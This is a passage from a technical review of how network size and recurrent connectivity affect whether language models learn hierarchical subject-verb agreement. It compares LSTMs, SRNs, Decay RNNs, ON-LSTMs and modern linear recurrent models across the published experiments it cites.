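With a compact code for k bracket types nested up to m deep, the SRN needs 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m units and the LSTM needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For three nested subjects, each singular or plural, the SRN needs 12 units and the LSTM needs 6. With 100,000 bracket types and a depth of three, the LSTM needs only 150 units. An older method, which gives every possible stack its own unit, would need about 10²⁰.

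LSTMs can learn such solutions, at least for brackets. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives, with 2 to 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of three or five. After 20 million symbols of training, the networks' error in predicting closing brackets was below 0.0001, on strings up to twice as long as any they had trained on.

None of this implies that recurrent networks prefer hierarchical rules. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) showed that the same saving is possible for languages without any hierarchy. If a stack discards its bottom item whenever a new one arrives, and nothing ever removes the top item, it holds the last few symbols, which an SRN can store just as compactly. By the same reasoning, a small network can store the grammatical number of the last three nouns as easily as that of three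 subjects waiting for their verbs, so a shortage of memory would not push it towards either rule.

### Agreement errors by network size

These calculations suggest that 50 units should be plenty for agreement. Yet when Linzen and colleagues tested a language model with 50 LSTM units in 2016, it chose the wrong verb form in about 70% of sentences with four attractors, which is worse than guessing.

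Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018). They used the same data (about 142,000 training sentences from Wikipedia and 1.2 million test sentences) and replaced all but the 10,000 most frequent words with their parts of speech. In the test sentences, every noun between subject and verb was an attractor. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which each model assigned a higher probability to the wrong verb form than to the correct one.

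| LSTM | No attractors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units (Linzen and colleagues) | 6.8 | 32.6 | ≈50 | ≈65 | ≈70 |
| 50 units | 2.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| 150 units | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| 250 units | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| 350 units | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |

Increasing the network from 50 to 150 units halved the errors on sentences with four attractors, but Kuncoro and colleagues found that perplexity differed by only about 10% between the two sizes. Sentences with several attractors make up about 1% of the test set, so a model can fail on most of them and still predict text well overall.

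Going from 250 to 350 units made no real difference. Ten 350-unit LSTMs that differed only in their random seed had error rates between 13.0% and 15.3% on sentences with four attractors, a far wider spread than the gap between the last two rows.

The networks in the first two rows are the same size, but their error rates with four attractors differ by about 35 points. That gap is larger than the 21 points between the 50-unit and 350-unit networks in the newer experiment. Kuncoro and colleagues attribute the earlier failure partly to a lack of capacity, but the 50-unit results suggest that training settings mattered at least as much.

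Size also did not help two much larger models. An existing language model trained on a billion words got 20.0% of the four-attractor sentences wrong, perhaps because its training text was a different kind of text. An LSTM with 1,800 units that read the text letter by letter, and so had to carry the subject's number over many more steps, got 27.8% wrong.

It is also unclear which rule the better networks had learned. In about 80% of the sentences with several attractors, the subject is the first noun, so a network could do well with the linear rule "agree with the first noun". When Kuncoro and colleagues tested the LSTM on sentences without this correlation, they concluded that first nouns had confounded its results. Part of the gain from extra units may therefore come from better memory for the first noun.

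### Building phrases instead of adding units

Kuncoro and colleagues then compared the LSTM with a recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, which generates a sentence together with its phrase structure. An RNNG keeps words and unfinished phrases on a stack. When a phrase is complete, the network replaces its parts on the stack with a single vector that combines them. In "The flowers in the vase are blooming", the whole subject is one item on the stack by the time the network generates "are", so "vase" is no longer a separate word close to the verb.

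With four attractors, the average error rate over ten seeds was 14.1% for the LSTM and 8.9% for the RNNG. The RNNG's worst run (9.8%) was better than the LSTM's best (13.0%). With two attractors the averages were close, at 5.8% and 5.5%, and with one or none the RNNG did slightly worse. Kuncoro and colleagues suggest that the RNNG's steps for building phrases put extra distance between a subject and a verb that would otherwise be close together.

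The RNNG had the advantage of learning from phrase-structure trees that a parser had produced. To test whether the trees alone explained the improvement, Kuncoro and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM on the same trees, written as sequences of words and phrase markers. With several attractors, this model did no better than the LSTM trained on words alone, so the improvement seems to come from combining phrases into single vectors.

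Another worry was that the parser had seen the whole sentence, including words after the verb. When the researchers instead built the trees word by word, on a smaller sample, the RNNG's error rate with four attractors fell further, from 9.4% to 7.1%.

The RNNG was nonetheless the worse language model, with a perplexity of 77.9 against 72.6 for the LSTM, so its advantage in agreement doesn't come from better prediction overall. Kuncoro and colleagues tuned each model's settings separately and did not equalise their sizes, but too few units probably didn't cause the LSTM's errors, since its error rate had already stopped falling at 250 units.

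### Where the gains flatten

The most systematic study of size is van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen's *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019). They trained 125 two-layer LSTMs, one for each combination of five layer sizes, five amounts of Wikipedia text and five samples of each amount. They tested the models on Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs, replacing the verbs with common ones such as "is" and "are" so that even the models trained on the least text had seen both forms.

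The comparison of neighbouring network sizes used Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the scores support a difference in accuracy over no difference. A value above 10 is strong evidence for a difference, and a value below 1 favours no difference.

| Units per layer | Bayes factor | Words of training text | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 768.5 | 2 to 10 million | 5508.8 |
| 200 to 400 | 63.5 | 10 to 20 million | 0.1 |
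| 400 to 800 | 0.2 | 20 to 40 million | 12.9 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 0.1 | 40 to 80 million | 0.2 |

Accuracy stopped improving at 400 units, although going from 400 to 1,600 multiplies the parameters in the recurrent layers by about 16. Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, found a similar pattern in LSTMs trained directly to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. Accuracy rose as the number of units increased from 50 to 150 to 450, but going to 1,350 added little. A second layer helped slightly, and going from two layers to four made no clear difference.

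Accuracy plateaued at a different level for each construction. When the verb directly followed its subject, every model trained on at least 10 million words scored above 99% on average. Agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "the author next to the guards has books", improved with network size up to 400 units and kept improving with more training text.

Object relative clauses were harder. When the clause began with "that", as in "the movie that the guards like has drama", larger layers raised accuracy only to about 80%. Without "that", accuracy levelled off around 70%. Accuracy on reflexives across a relative clause stayed between 61% and 76% regardless of network or corpus size.

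The models also did badly on "the authors laugh and have books", where no other noun comes between the subject and the second verb. The larger models trained on more text did better on a longer version, "the authors know many different languages and have books", than on the short one. If limited memory caused the error, the longer sentence should have been harder, so the error probably has another cause.

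Van Schijndel and colleagues estimated that the LSTMs would need more than 10 billion words of training text to match people on the constructions where the models still fell short. They concluded that learning syntax from realistic amounts of text probably requires a stronger inductive bias or explicit training on syntax. The estimate assumes that each doubling of the text removes the same share of errors, and it varies greatly with the doubling used to measure that share. For the longer coordinated sentences, one doubling gives an estimate of 10 billion words and another gives a 79-digit number.

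The plateaus also depend on the training recipe. Kuncoro and co-authors showed this in 2019 by retraining an LSTM and getting better scores on Marvin and Linzen's sentences. Even so, the plateaus show that adding units alone doesn't make an LSTM reliably learn the hierarchical rule from ordinary text.

### Two units out of 1,300

A trained network may use little of its state for agreement. In the LSTM described above, Lakretz and colleagues found one singular unit and one plural unit among 1,300. The learned weights between these two units make each suppress the other, so together they store one bit over long distances, marking a single subject as singular or plural.

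On a mixed test set of natural sentences from Wikipedia, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit lowered it by less than ten percentage points. The singular unit was just as necessary, but this was clear only on constructed sentences that controlled the grammatical number of both nouns.

A network with one such store should fail when two long-distance agreements overlap. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the store already holds the number of "boys" when "father" arrives. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction on an LSTM of the same size trained on Italian, after finding a similarly small set of units for number and gender. The network handled the outer agreement (as in "boys" and "know")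 but scored below chance on the inner one (as in "father" and "watches"). Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance.

The Italian network's size doesn't explain its failure, because it had far more than the 12 units that suffice for three nested subjects. Training on Wikipedia, where such sentences are rare, had not led it to develop a second store. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reports a similar failure in Transformers, so the problem isn't specific to recurrent networks.

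Experiments on artificial sentences support the same conclusion. Lakretz (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained six types of recurrent network on a small grammar that controlled sentence length and nesting depth separately. All six generalized to longer distances between subject and verb than they had seen in training, but none generalized systematically to deeper nesting, not even those with a built-in stack. The bracket experiments of Hewitt and colleagues fit this pattern, because their test strings were longer than the training strings but no deeper.

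### The problem of matching sizes

Size affects scores, so a fair comparison between designs needs networks of the same size. But an LSTM layer has four times as many parameters as an SRN layer with the same number of units, and a GRU layer has three times as many, so an experimenter can match units or parameters but not both. If each word enters the network as a vector of 100 numbers, an SRN layer with d units has d² + 100d + d parameters.

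| Design | Parameters with 100 units | Units with at most 80,400 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SRN | 20,100 | 237 |
| GRU | 60,300 | 120 |
| LSTM | 80,400 | 100 |

Even these counts depend on what is included. An LSTM unit carries two numbers from word to word, one in the cell and one in h(t), so 100 units could count as 200. The output vectors also add parameters. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and output vectors as wide as h(t), the output vectors have 2.37 million parameters in the 237-unit SRN and 1 million in the 100-unit LSTM, both far more than either recurrent layer contains.

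In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) trained SRNs, GRUs, LSTMs and other designs to memorise random pairs of inputs and labels, tuning each design extensively. All the designs stored roughly five bits about the task per parameter and about one number from the input per unit. Matching networks by parameters therefore equalises how much they can learn about English in general, while matching them by units equalises how much they can remember about the current sentence.

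Collins and colleagues found that the limit on parameters explained language-modelling performance far better than the limit on units, which favours matching parameters when networks are compared on perplexity. It is less clear whether to match parameters or units when the test is sentences with four attractors. Kuncoro and colleagues' increase from 50 to 150 units doesn't answer this, because it tripled the size of the state and also multiplied the recurrent layer's parameters by about six.

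Published comparisons often use networks with unequal layer sizes or unequal parameter counts. *How much complexity does an RNN architecture need to learn syntax-sensitive dependencies?* (Bhatt, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares language models that include an LSTM with 5.6 million parameters, a GRU with 4.2 million and the paper's own simpler design, the Decay RNN, with 1.4 million. Equal layer sizes would produce this ratio of 4 to 3 to 1. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 52.73 and the Decay RNN 76.67, and the LSTM's fourfold advantage in parameters could account for some of that gap.

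Training each design at several sizes and comparing the curves is safer. If an LSTM still outperforms an SRN after both have stopped improving with size, the gap is unlikely to come from a shortage of units or parameters. It could still come from training rather than from a preference for one rule, since Collins and colleagues found that SRNs had slightly more capacity than gated networks but were far harder to train.

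## Connectivity: signed, diagonal and ordered connections between units

An SRN with 650 units has 422,500 recurrent weights, and training can give each one any value. Some designs fix the sign of each unit's outgoing weights. Others remove the connections between different units, or order the units so that the network cannot erase one without erasing all those below it. Each restriction could plausibly affect the grammar a network learns, but experiments so far have not firmly linked any of them to the hierarchical rule.

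### The Decay RNN

In the mammalian brain, a neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all, a regularity known as Dale's law. The voltage across a neuron's membrane also fades after each signal. Bhatt and colleagues built both properties into a recurrent network, the Decay RNN:

c(t) = (ReLU(W) W_dale) h(t−1) + U x(t) + b

h(t) = f(α h(t−1) + (1 − α) c(t))

ReLU(W) replaces every negative entry of W with 0. W_dale is a diagonal matrix whose first 80% of diagonal entries are 1 and last 20% are −1, a ratio based on the mammalian brain. Multiplying ReLU(W) by W_dale flips the sign of the last 20% of the columns. Column j holds the outgoing weights of unit j, so each unit is purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. Results did not depend on which units were inhibitory.

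This constrains how a network can store grammatical number. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues examined, the singular unit and the plural unit suppress each other. An excitatory plural unit in a Decay RNN can't lower a singular unit directly. It has to raise an inhibitory unit, which then lowers the singular unit one word later. (This assumes that states are never negative, as in the paper's classification experiments, where f was ReLU. The language models used tanh, and there an inhibitory unit with a negative value raises the units it connects to.)

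The decay parameter α is a single learned number between 0 and 1, shared by all units and all words, so it works like a GRU update gate fixed at one value. When the network learned to judge whether sentences were grammatical, α settled near 0.8 from every starting value. If a unit kept its value by leakage alone, about 0.21 of a signal would survive seven words and about 0.01 would survive 20. An excitatory unit can keep more of its value by exciting itself, and with a self-connection of 1 it keeps all of it (0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1). An inhibitory unit can't offset the decay this way because its self-connection is zero or negative.

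Bhatt and colleagues also trained a version without signed units, in which W is unrestricted. Putting its two equations together gives

h(t) = f((αI + (1 − α)W) h(t−1) + (1 − α)(U x(t) + b))

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is an SRN with recurrent matrix αI + (1 − α)W. Since W can be anything, so can that matrix, and the unsigned Decay RNN can therefore compute exactly what an SRN with the same f and the same number of units can.

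The SRN and the Decay RNN differ in where training starts. An SRN typically starts with small random recurrent weights, so its units lose earlier information almost at once. The Decay RNN starts with about 0.8 on the diagonal, so each unit already retains information from several words back, and the gradient can travel back along the same path. If both use the same f, any gap between their scores comes from training, not expressive power.

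### Number prediction and grammaticality judgement

Bhatt and colleagues trained one-layer networks with 50 units on about 157,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on about 1.4 million. In the first task, number prediction, the network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. In the second, it reads a whole sentence and judges whether the sentence is grammatical. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

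| Network | Number prediction | Grammaticality judgement |
|---|---|---|
| SRN | 97.7 | 50.1 |
| Decay RNN without cross-unit connections | 97.4 | 86.0 |
| Decay RNN | 98.7 | 95.5 |
| Decay RNN without signed units | 98.7 | 96.8 |
| Older excitatory-inhibitory network | 94.7 | 84.5 |
| GRU | 98.8 | 94.3 |
| LSTM | 98.6 | 95.8 |

The designs score almost the same on number prediction. Most Wikipedia sentences have no attractor (a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number), so a network can score well without finding the subject. The text also always stops just before the verb, which marks where the network must predict the number. In grammaticality judgment, the network gets one label for the whole sentence and has to work out which word was wrong.

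The SRN did no better than guessing on the second task, while the unsigned Decay RNN reached 96.8%. By the argument above, the SRN most likely failed to train. Its score doesn't show that it is biased toward a different rule, because a network at 50% on an even mix has not learned any useful rule.

The version without cross-unit connections drops W entirely:

h(t) = f(α h(t−1) + (1 − α)(U x(t) + b))

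In this version of the network, each unit depends only on its own past and the new word. The network reached 86.0%, far above the SRN and almost ten points below the full Decay RNN. Slow decay alone therefore provides most of the full model's accuracy, and the connections between units add the rest.

Signed units seemed to cost a little accuracy on Wikipedia sentences (95.5% against 96.8%). On sentences constructed from Marvin and Linzen's templates, the order reversed:

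| Constructed sentences | Decay RNN | Without signed units |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across an object relative clause without "that", animate subject | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Reflexive in a sentential complement | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Agreement in long coordinated verb phrases | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that Dale's law acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The evidence is thin. It comes from three tests picked from a longer list, and on two of them the better network scored between 45% and 53%, about what guessing would give. Trained as language models, the same two designs had almost identical perplexities (76.67 and 76.88).

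They also varied how many nouns between the subject and verb had the same grammatical number as the subject, while keeping the distance from subject to verb at seven words, with exactly one attractor.

| Extra nouns matching the subject | Decay RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7 | 90.4 |
| 1 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 95.6 |

A single matching noun halved the errors of both networks, though it shouldn't matter to a network that follows the hierarchical rule. Both must have been using the nouns near the verb as well as the subject. Sorting sentences only by the number of attractors hides this, because two sentences with one attractor each may contain different numbers of matching nouns.

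### Ranks over nineteen syntactic tests

Bhatt and colleagues also trained two-layer language models with 650 units per layer on 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested them on Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs. They ranked the models on each of 19 tests, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks. The averages were close together except for the SRN's, which was the worst at 5.94. They concluded that no sequential recurrent design consistently outperforms the others.

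Their comparison includes the ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM), explained below. They took its scores from *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the model, rather than training it themselves.

The models rank differently on different phenomena, which the average over all tests hides. The last three columns of the table rank the same scores separately for each phenomenon, leaving out the SRN and giving tied models the better rank.

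| Model | All 19 tests | Agreement (10) | Reflexives (3) | NPIs (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM | 2.94 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| GRU | 3.00 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| LSTM | 3.31 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Decay RNN | 3.52 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Decay RNN without signed units | 3.68 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Decay RNN without cross-unit connections | 4.73 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The ON-LSTM ranks first on agreement and last on NPIs. The network without cross-unit connections ranks last on agreement by a wide margin but second on NPIs. If connectivity produced a general preference for hierarchical rules, the networks should rank in roughly the same order in each column.

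The NPI column probably provides little evidence about grammar. Of the 36 scores behind it, 22 are below the 50% expected from guessing, and some are close to zero. A score of 1% on a minimal pair test is too low to come from guessing, so something other than the NPI rule, such as a preference for certain opening words, must be determining the model's answers.

The agreement column has its own problem, because the ON-LSTM was trained in a different laboratory. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM alongside it, with the same layers, units and training text as Bhatt and colleagues' LSTM but a different training recipe. Replacing Bhatt and colleagues' LSTM with this one improves the LSTM's mean rank on agreement from 2.8 to 2.2 and worsens the ON-LSTM's from 2.1 to 2.4, which puts the LSTM ahead.

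Ranking also discards the size of each difference and weights all tests equally, although the simple agreement test has 140 pairs and each test of agreement across an object relative clause has 22,000.

The Decay RNN did best on those object relative clauses, scoring 64% when the clause began with "that" and 65% when it did not, compared with 55% and 51% for the LSTM. This is weak evidence for a benefit of decay, because the LSTM in this comparison was probably far from the best an LSTM can do. The LSTMs of van Schijndel and colleagues reached about 80% and 70% on these constructions, though their test sentences used more common verbs.

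The LSTM has four times as many parameters, which also affects the ranks. Parameter counts differ even within the Decay RNN family, since removing the cross-unit connections reduces the recurrent layers from 1.4 million parameters to 0.55 million. Agreement scores then drop and perplexity rises from 76.67 to 86.42, but these changes may result from either the lost connections or the smaller network.

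### Diagonal recurrence then and now

The network without cross-unit connections has a diagonal recurrent matrix, as do many of the linear recurrent layers that language models use in 2026. In Mamba, for example, A(t) in the update s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) is diagonal, so information passes between units only when one layer's output is passed to the next. Diagonal matrices are attractive mainly because they require less computation. For 650 units, a diagonal matrix has 650 entries, compared with 422,500 for a full one.

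The resemblance to the ablated Decay RNN is limited, because the ablated network has one decay rate for everything it reads. Suppose "keys" adds 1 to a unit and "cabinet" subtracts 1. Ignoring f, the value after "The keys to the cabinet" is proportional to 0.8³ − 1, or about −0.49, which favors a singular verb. In a single layer of this kind, a noun three words back always counts about half as much as it would if it were the current word, whether or not it is the subject. This strong built-in preference for recent words is consistent with the network's 53% on agreement across a prepositional phrase.

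In Mamba, the decay rate of each unit depends on the input. A unit can be cleared at "keys" and keep 99% of its value at each of the next three words, as in the LSTM example earlier, without any connection to other units. Within one layer, however, the decay rate can't depend on the rest of the recurrent state. The gates of the QRNN have the same limitation, and Merrill and colleagues found that a second layer largely makes up for it. A lower layer could detect that a relative clause has begun, and a higher layer could then hold the subject's number until the clause ends.

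The range of allowed multipliers also affects what a unit can track. A unit whose multiplier always lies between 0 and 1 can only keep its value or let it fade. If the multiplier can be −1, the unit can flip its sign each time some word occurs, and so track whether the word has occurred an odd or even number of times. When the matrix is diagonal, these multipliers are its eigenvalues, the term researchers use for the general case. According to *ARWKV* (2025), a wider range of eigenvalues gives RWKV-7, another linear recurrent design, better state tracking than Transformers. RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet also go beyond diagonal matrices, with multipliers that mix parts of the state. None of this necessarily helps with agreement, because sentences rarely require a reader to track whether a count is odd or even.

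### Grammar scores of modern recurrent models

*BabyHGRN* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2024) compared several of these designs on BLiMP. It was an entry in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on 10 or 100 million words, far less text than is usual. The main model was HGRN2, a linear recurrent network with forget gates whose minimum value rises from the lower layers to the upper ones, so the upper layers forget more slowly. The word "hierarchically" in the model's full name, hierarchically gated recurrent network, refers to these layers and not to phrase structure.

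They trained five designs on the same 10 million words:

| Design | Parameters | Layers | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 300 million | 2 | 62.3 |
| Transformer | 360 million | 22 | 62.6 |
| Mamba | 350 million | 48 | 64.4 |
| xLSTM | 340 million | 48 | 64.7 |
| HGRN2 | 360 million | 26 | 67.1 |

The xLSTM is a modernised LSTM, here built only from a variant called mLSTM, which can process a text in parallel because its gates do not read the previous state. The LSTM is therefore the only one of the four recurrent designs with a full matrix of connections between units over time. Removing those connections hurt the Decay RNN, but Mamba, xLSTM and HGRN2 lack them and still did better than the LSTM.

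These results are weak evidence that diagonal recurrence helps grammar. The LSTM had two layers and the others had 26 or more, so depth could explain the gap just as well as connectivity. Haller and colleagues also chose each design's learning rate and stopping point by its scores on the benchmarks themselves, and they report one score per design with no estimate of variation between seeds. They compare the five designs only on the BLiMP average, so it isn't clear whether HGRN2 gained its points on agreement or elsewhere.

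Their later experiments with HGRN2 give a sense of scale. Here the architecture stays the same and other things change, one after another:

| HGRN2 trained with | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 million words of the contest's text | 67.1 |
| 100 million words of the contest's text | 69.4 |
| 100 million words from a more varied collection | 72.9 |
| The same, with about a billion parameters and a lower learning rate | 74.5 |
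| The same, also learning to match an earlier model's predictions | 77.5 |

These changes raised the score by more than ten points, while the best and worst of the five designs differed by less than five. Two 2024 models with different architectures usually also differ in several of these respects, in which case a BLiMP gap of a few points is almost no evidence about the architecture.

A more controlled comparison changes one component and keeps the rest the same. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), another entry in the contest, replaces attention with mLSTM in a model that otherwise follows the Qwen family of Transformers. The two models being compared can then have the same depth and surrounding layers.

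### Ordered updates in the ON-LSTM

Phrases nest, so when a large phrase ends, every smaller phrase inside it has ended too. Shen and colleagues designed an LSTM to mirror this in its memory. Its units have a fixed order, from short-lived to long-lived, and its gates can erase a unit only if they also erase all the units before it.

The gates use a function called cumax, which is a softmax followed by a running total. Suppose the cell has four blocks of units. If the softmax gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10, the running totals are 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 1.00. The values never fall from one block to the next, and they mark a soft boundary, here between the second block and the third. The ON-LSTM computes two such master gates at each word:

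master forget gate: F(t) = cumax(W_F h(t−1) + U_F x(t) + b_F)

master input gate: I(t) = 1 − cumax(W_I h(t−1) + U_I x(t) + b_I)

F rises along the order, so the network erases the short-lived blocks first. I falls along the order, so new words always reach the short-lived blocks first. The ordinary gates f(t) and i(t) still exist, but they matter only where the master gates overlap, in the region ω(t) = F(t) ∘ I(t):

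forget gate used: f'(t) = f(t) ∘ ω(t) + (F(t) − ω(t))

input gate used: i'(t) = i(t) ∘ ω(t) + (I(t) − ω(t))

cell: c(t) = f'(t) ∘ c(t−1) + i'(t) ∘ k(t)

If the master gates are exactly 0 or 1, a block where only F is 1 keeps its value, and a block where only I is 1 takes the new candidate k(t). A block where both are 1 behaves like an ordinary LSTM, and a block where both are 0 goes to zero.

The invented gate values below show how this could handle "The keys to the cabinet".

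| Word | F, blocks 1 to 4 | I, blocks 1 to 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Blocks 1 to 3 store "keys" |
| to | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Block 1 stores "to" |
| the | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Block 1 stores "the" |
| cabinet | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Blocks 1 and 2 store "cabinet", block 3 keeps "keys" |

At the verb, block 3 still holds a plural noun, so the model can predict "are". The order makes this nested storage convenient but doesn't rule out the linear rule. The model could instead read the number from block 1 or 2, which hold "cabinet", or it could set F to 0, 0, 0, 1 at every noun and lose "keys".

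Shen and colleagues tested the design on four tasks. In language modelling on newspaper text, a three-layer ON-LSTM reached a perplexity of 56.17, compared with 57.3 for a strong LSTM of the same width and depth. Ten units share each master gate value, so the extra gates add only about a million parameters to 24 million.

On Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs, Shen and colleagues' ON-LSTM beat their own LSTM on agreement across relative clauses, for example by 66% to 60% when the noun before the clause is also the clause's subject. The two scored within a point of each other on agreement across a prepositional phrase and in long coordinated verb phrases. The LSTM won all five tests of short-distance agreement, by one to four points. Shen and colleagues suggest that 650 units may be too few to store both long-lived and short-lived information. If so, reserving units for long storage would lower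 accuracy on short-distance agreement, and this would be a real effect of the ordering, but they didn't check by running these tests on larger models.

The third task was logical inference. A network reads two formulas built from six variables with "and", "or" and "not", and classifies the relation between them, such as entailment or contradiction. Both networks trained on formulas with up to six operators. The ON-LSTM was more accurate on all but the shortest formulas, and its lead grew on formulas longer than those in training.

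An advantage like this doesn't need ordered units. *A Unifying Framework of Bilinear LSTMs* (Rajpal and Low, 2019) instead lets the new word alter the connections between the LSTM's units. It adds terms to the usual weighted sums of x(t) and h(t−1) that multiply a weighted sum of the word by a weighted sum of the state, so a word like "that" can change how strongly one unit affects another.

A full set of products would need a weight for every pair of word and state positions, in every gate of every unit. Rajpal and Low's bilinear LSTM used a shared pool of 62 products instead, and they cut the number of units from 650 to 622 so that it had no more parameters than the LSTM. It outscored the ON-LSTM on logical inference. On long-distance agreement, with each test weighted by its number of pairs, it averaged 62% over five runs, compared with 60% for the ON-LSTM and 57% for the LSTM of Shen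 and colleagues.

The bilinear model was slightly worse than that LSTM on short-distance agreement (83% against 85%), the same trade-off as the ON-LSTM's. Its new terms also needed their own learning rate to train stably, which added a setting to tune that the other models lacked. Differences of two to five points between models from two laboratories are too small to show that either kind of connection matters.

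### Trees read off the gates

The fourth task, which drew the most attention, was unsupervised parsing. Shen and colleagues trained the ON-LSTM only to predict words, then used its master forget gate to derive a phrase structure for each sentence. At each word, they estimated how many units the gate erased. A high estimate should mean that a large phrase has just ended. Their procedure splits the sentence before the word with the highest estimate, then splits each part the same way until only single words remain. If the highest estimate in "The keys to the cabinet are old" falls on "are", the first split correctly separates "The keys to the cabinet" from "are old".

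Shen and colleagues compared the ON-LSTM's trees with those that linguists had assigned to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The score is F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are right with the share of the linguists' phrases that were recovered. The model's second layer reached 47.7 on the test set, the best result for this task at the time. Shen and colleagues took this as evidence that the ordering matches the structure linguists describe.

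Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, repeated the procedure with a standard two-layer LSTM, which has no order among its units and had about as many parameters as the ON-LSTM. They summed the forget gate's values at each word to measure how much the network was forgetting.

| Source of the trees | Sentences up to 10 words | Test set |
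|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 35.2 | 20.0 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 54.0 | 36.6 |
| LSTM, both layers | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| LSTM, both layers, mirror-image procedure | 46.3 | 33.8 |
| Always split off the first word | 56.6 | 39.8 |
| Random trees | 31.7 | 18.4 |

On the test set, the LSTM scores within a point of the ON-LSTM's best layer, so the result does not require ordered units. The ON-LSTM still leads by five points on short sentences, and its other two layers do worse than splitting off the first word each time.

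Dyer and colleagues then found that the procedure itself cannot produce some trees. In "some trees grow branches leftwards", the right structure first separates "some trees" from the rest, then groups "grow branches". To make the first split, "grow" must have the highest value in the sentence. It then also has the highest value in "grow branches leftwards", so the procedure splits it off by itself and cannot group it with "branches" alone. The procedure can produce 13 of the 14 possible binary trees for five words and 2,327 of the 4,862 for ten, and the share keeps shrinking towards zero as sentences get longer.

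The procedure also favors right-branching trees, which group each word with everything after it. English sentences mostly branch this way, so this bias raises the score. With the mirror-image procedure, which favors left-branching trees, the LSTM scored 13 points lower on the test set. Dyer and colleagues concluded that a parser well matched to English can make LSTMs look more syntactic than they are.

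The parsing procedure's bias toward right-leaning trees doesn't fully explain the LSTM's score, though. With random values in place of the gates, the same procedure averages only 19.9 on the test set, so the LSTM's gates carry some information about where phrases end. The parsing scores are no evidence that ordered units carry more of it. They also don't settle whether the ON-LSTM has some other kind of hierarchical bias. A better test of that would use training data that fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule. On such data, McCoy and colleagues found a consistent hierarchical preference only in networks that were given the tree.

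### Networks that induce trees

Later designs build the tree into the computation, so it doesn't have to be read off the gates by a separate procedure. The Tree Transformer restricts attention to words that the model has grouped into the same phrase, and the groups grow larger at each layer. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained one on 51 million tokens and found only weak preferences among possible trees. The probability that two neighbouring words belong together was close to 50% everywhere in the first layer and 75% in the second. In phrases like "the happy dog", the model usually grouped "the" with "happy" before grouping "happy" with "dog", contrary to most accounts of English. It was only slightly better than a plain Transformer at detecting agreement errors. Ginn studied attention rather than recurrence, but the result raises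 the same doubt as the analysis by Dyer and colleagues, that a mechanism designed to represent phrases may not end up representing them.

The broadest comparison is *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, which trained three tree-inducing designs and a plain Transformer, each with about 15 million parameters, on about 100 million tokens of English. UDGN, the design closest to a recurrent network, uses a bidirectional LSTM to estimate which word each word depends on. Attention layers then use these estimates to determine which words to combine. GPST builds a tree of phrases as it generates the sentence, and StructFormer uses a convolutional network to find the tree.

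| BLiMP category (%) | Transformer | UDGN | StructFormer | GPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 85.6 | 73.8 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Reflexives and similar pronouns | 87.8 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 87.8 |
| NPIs | 78.6 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Mean of all categories | 76.3 | 69.8 | 73.5 | 72.4 |

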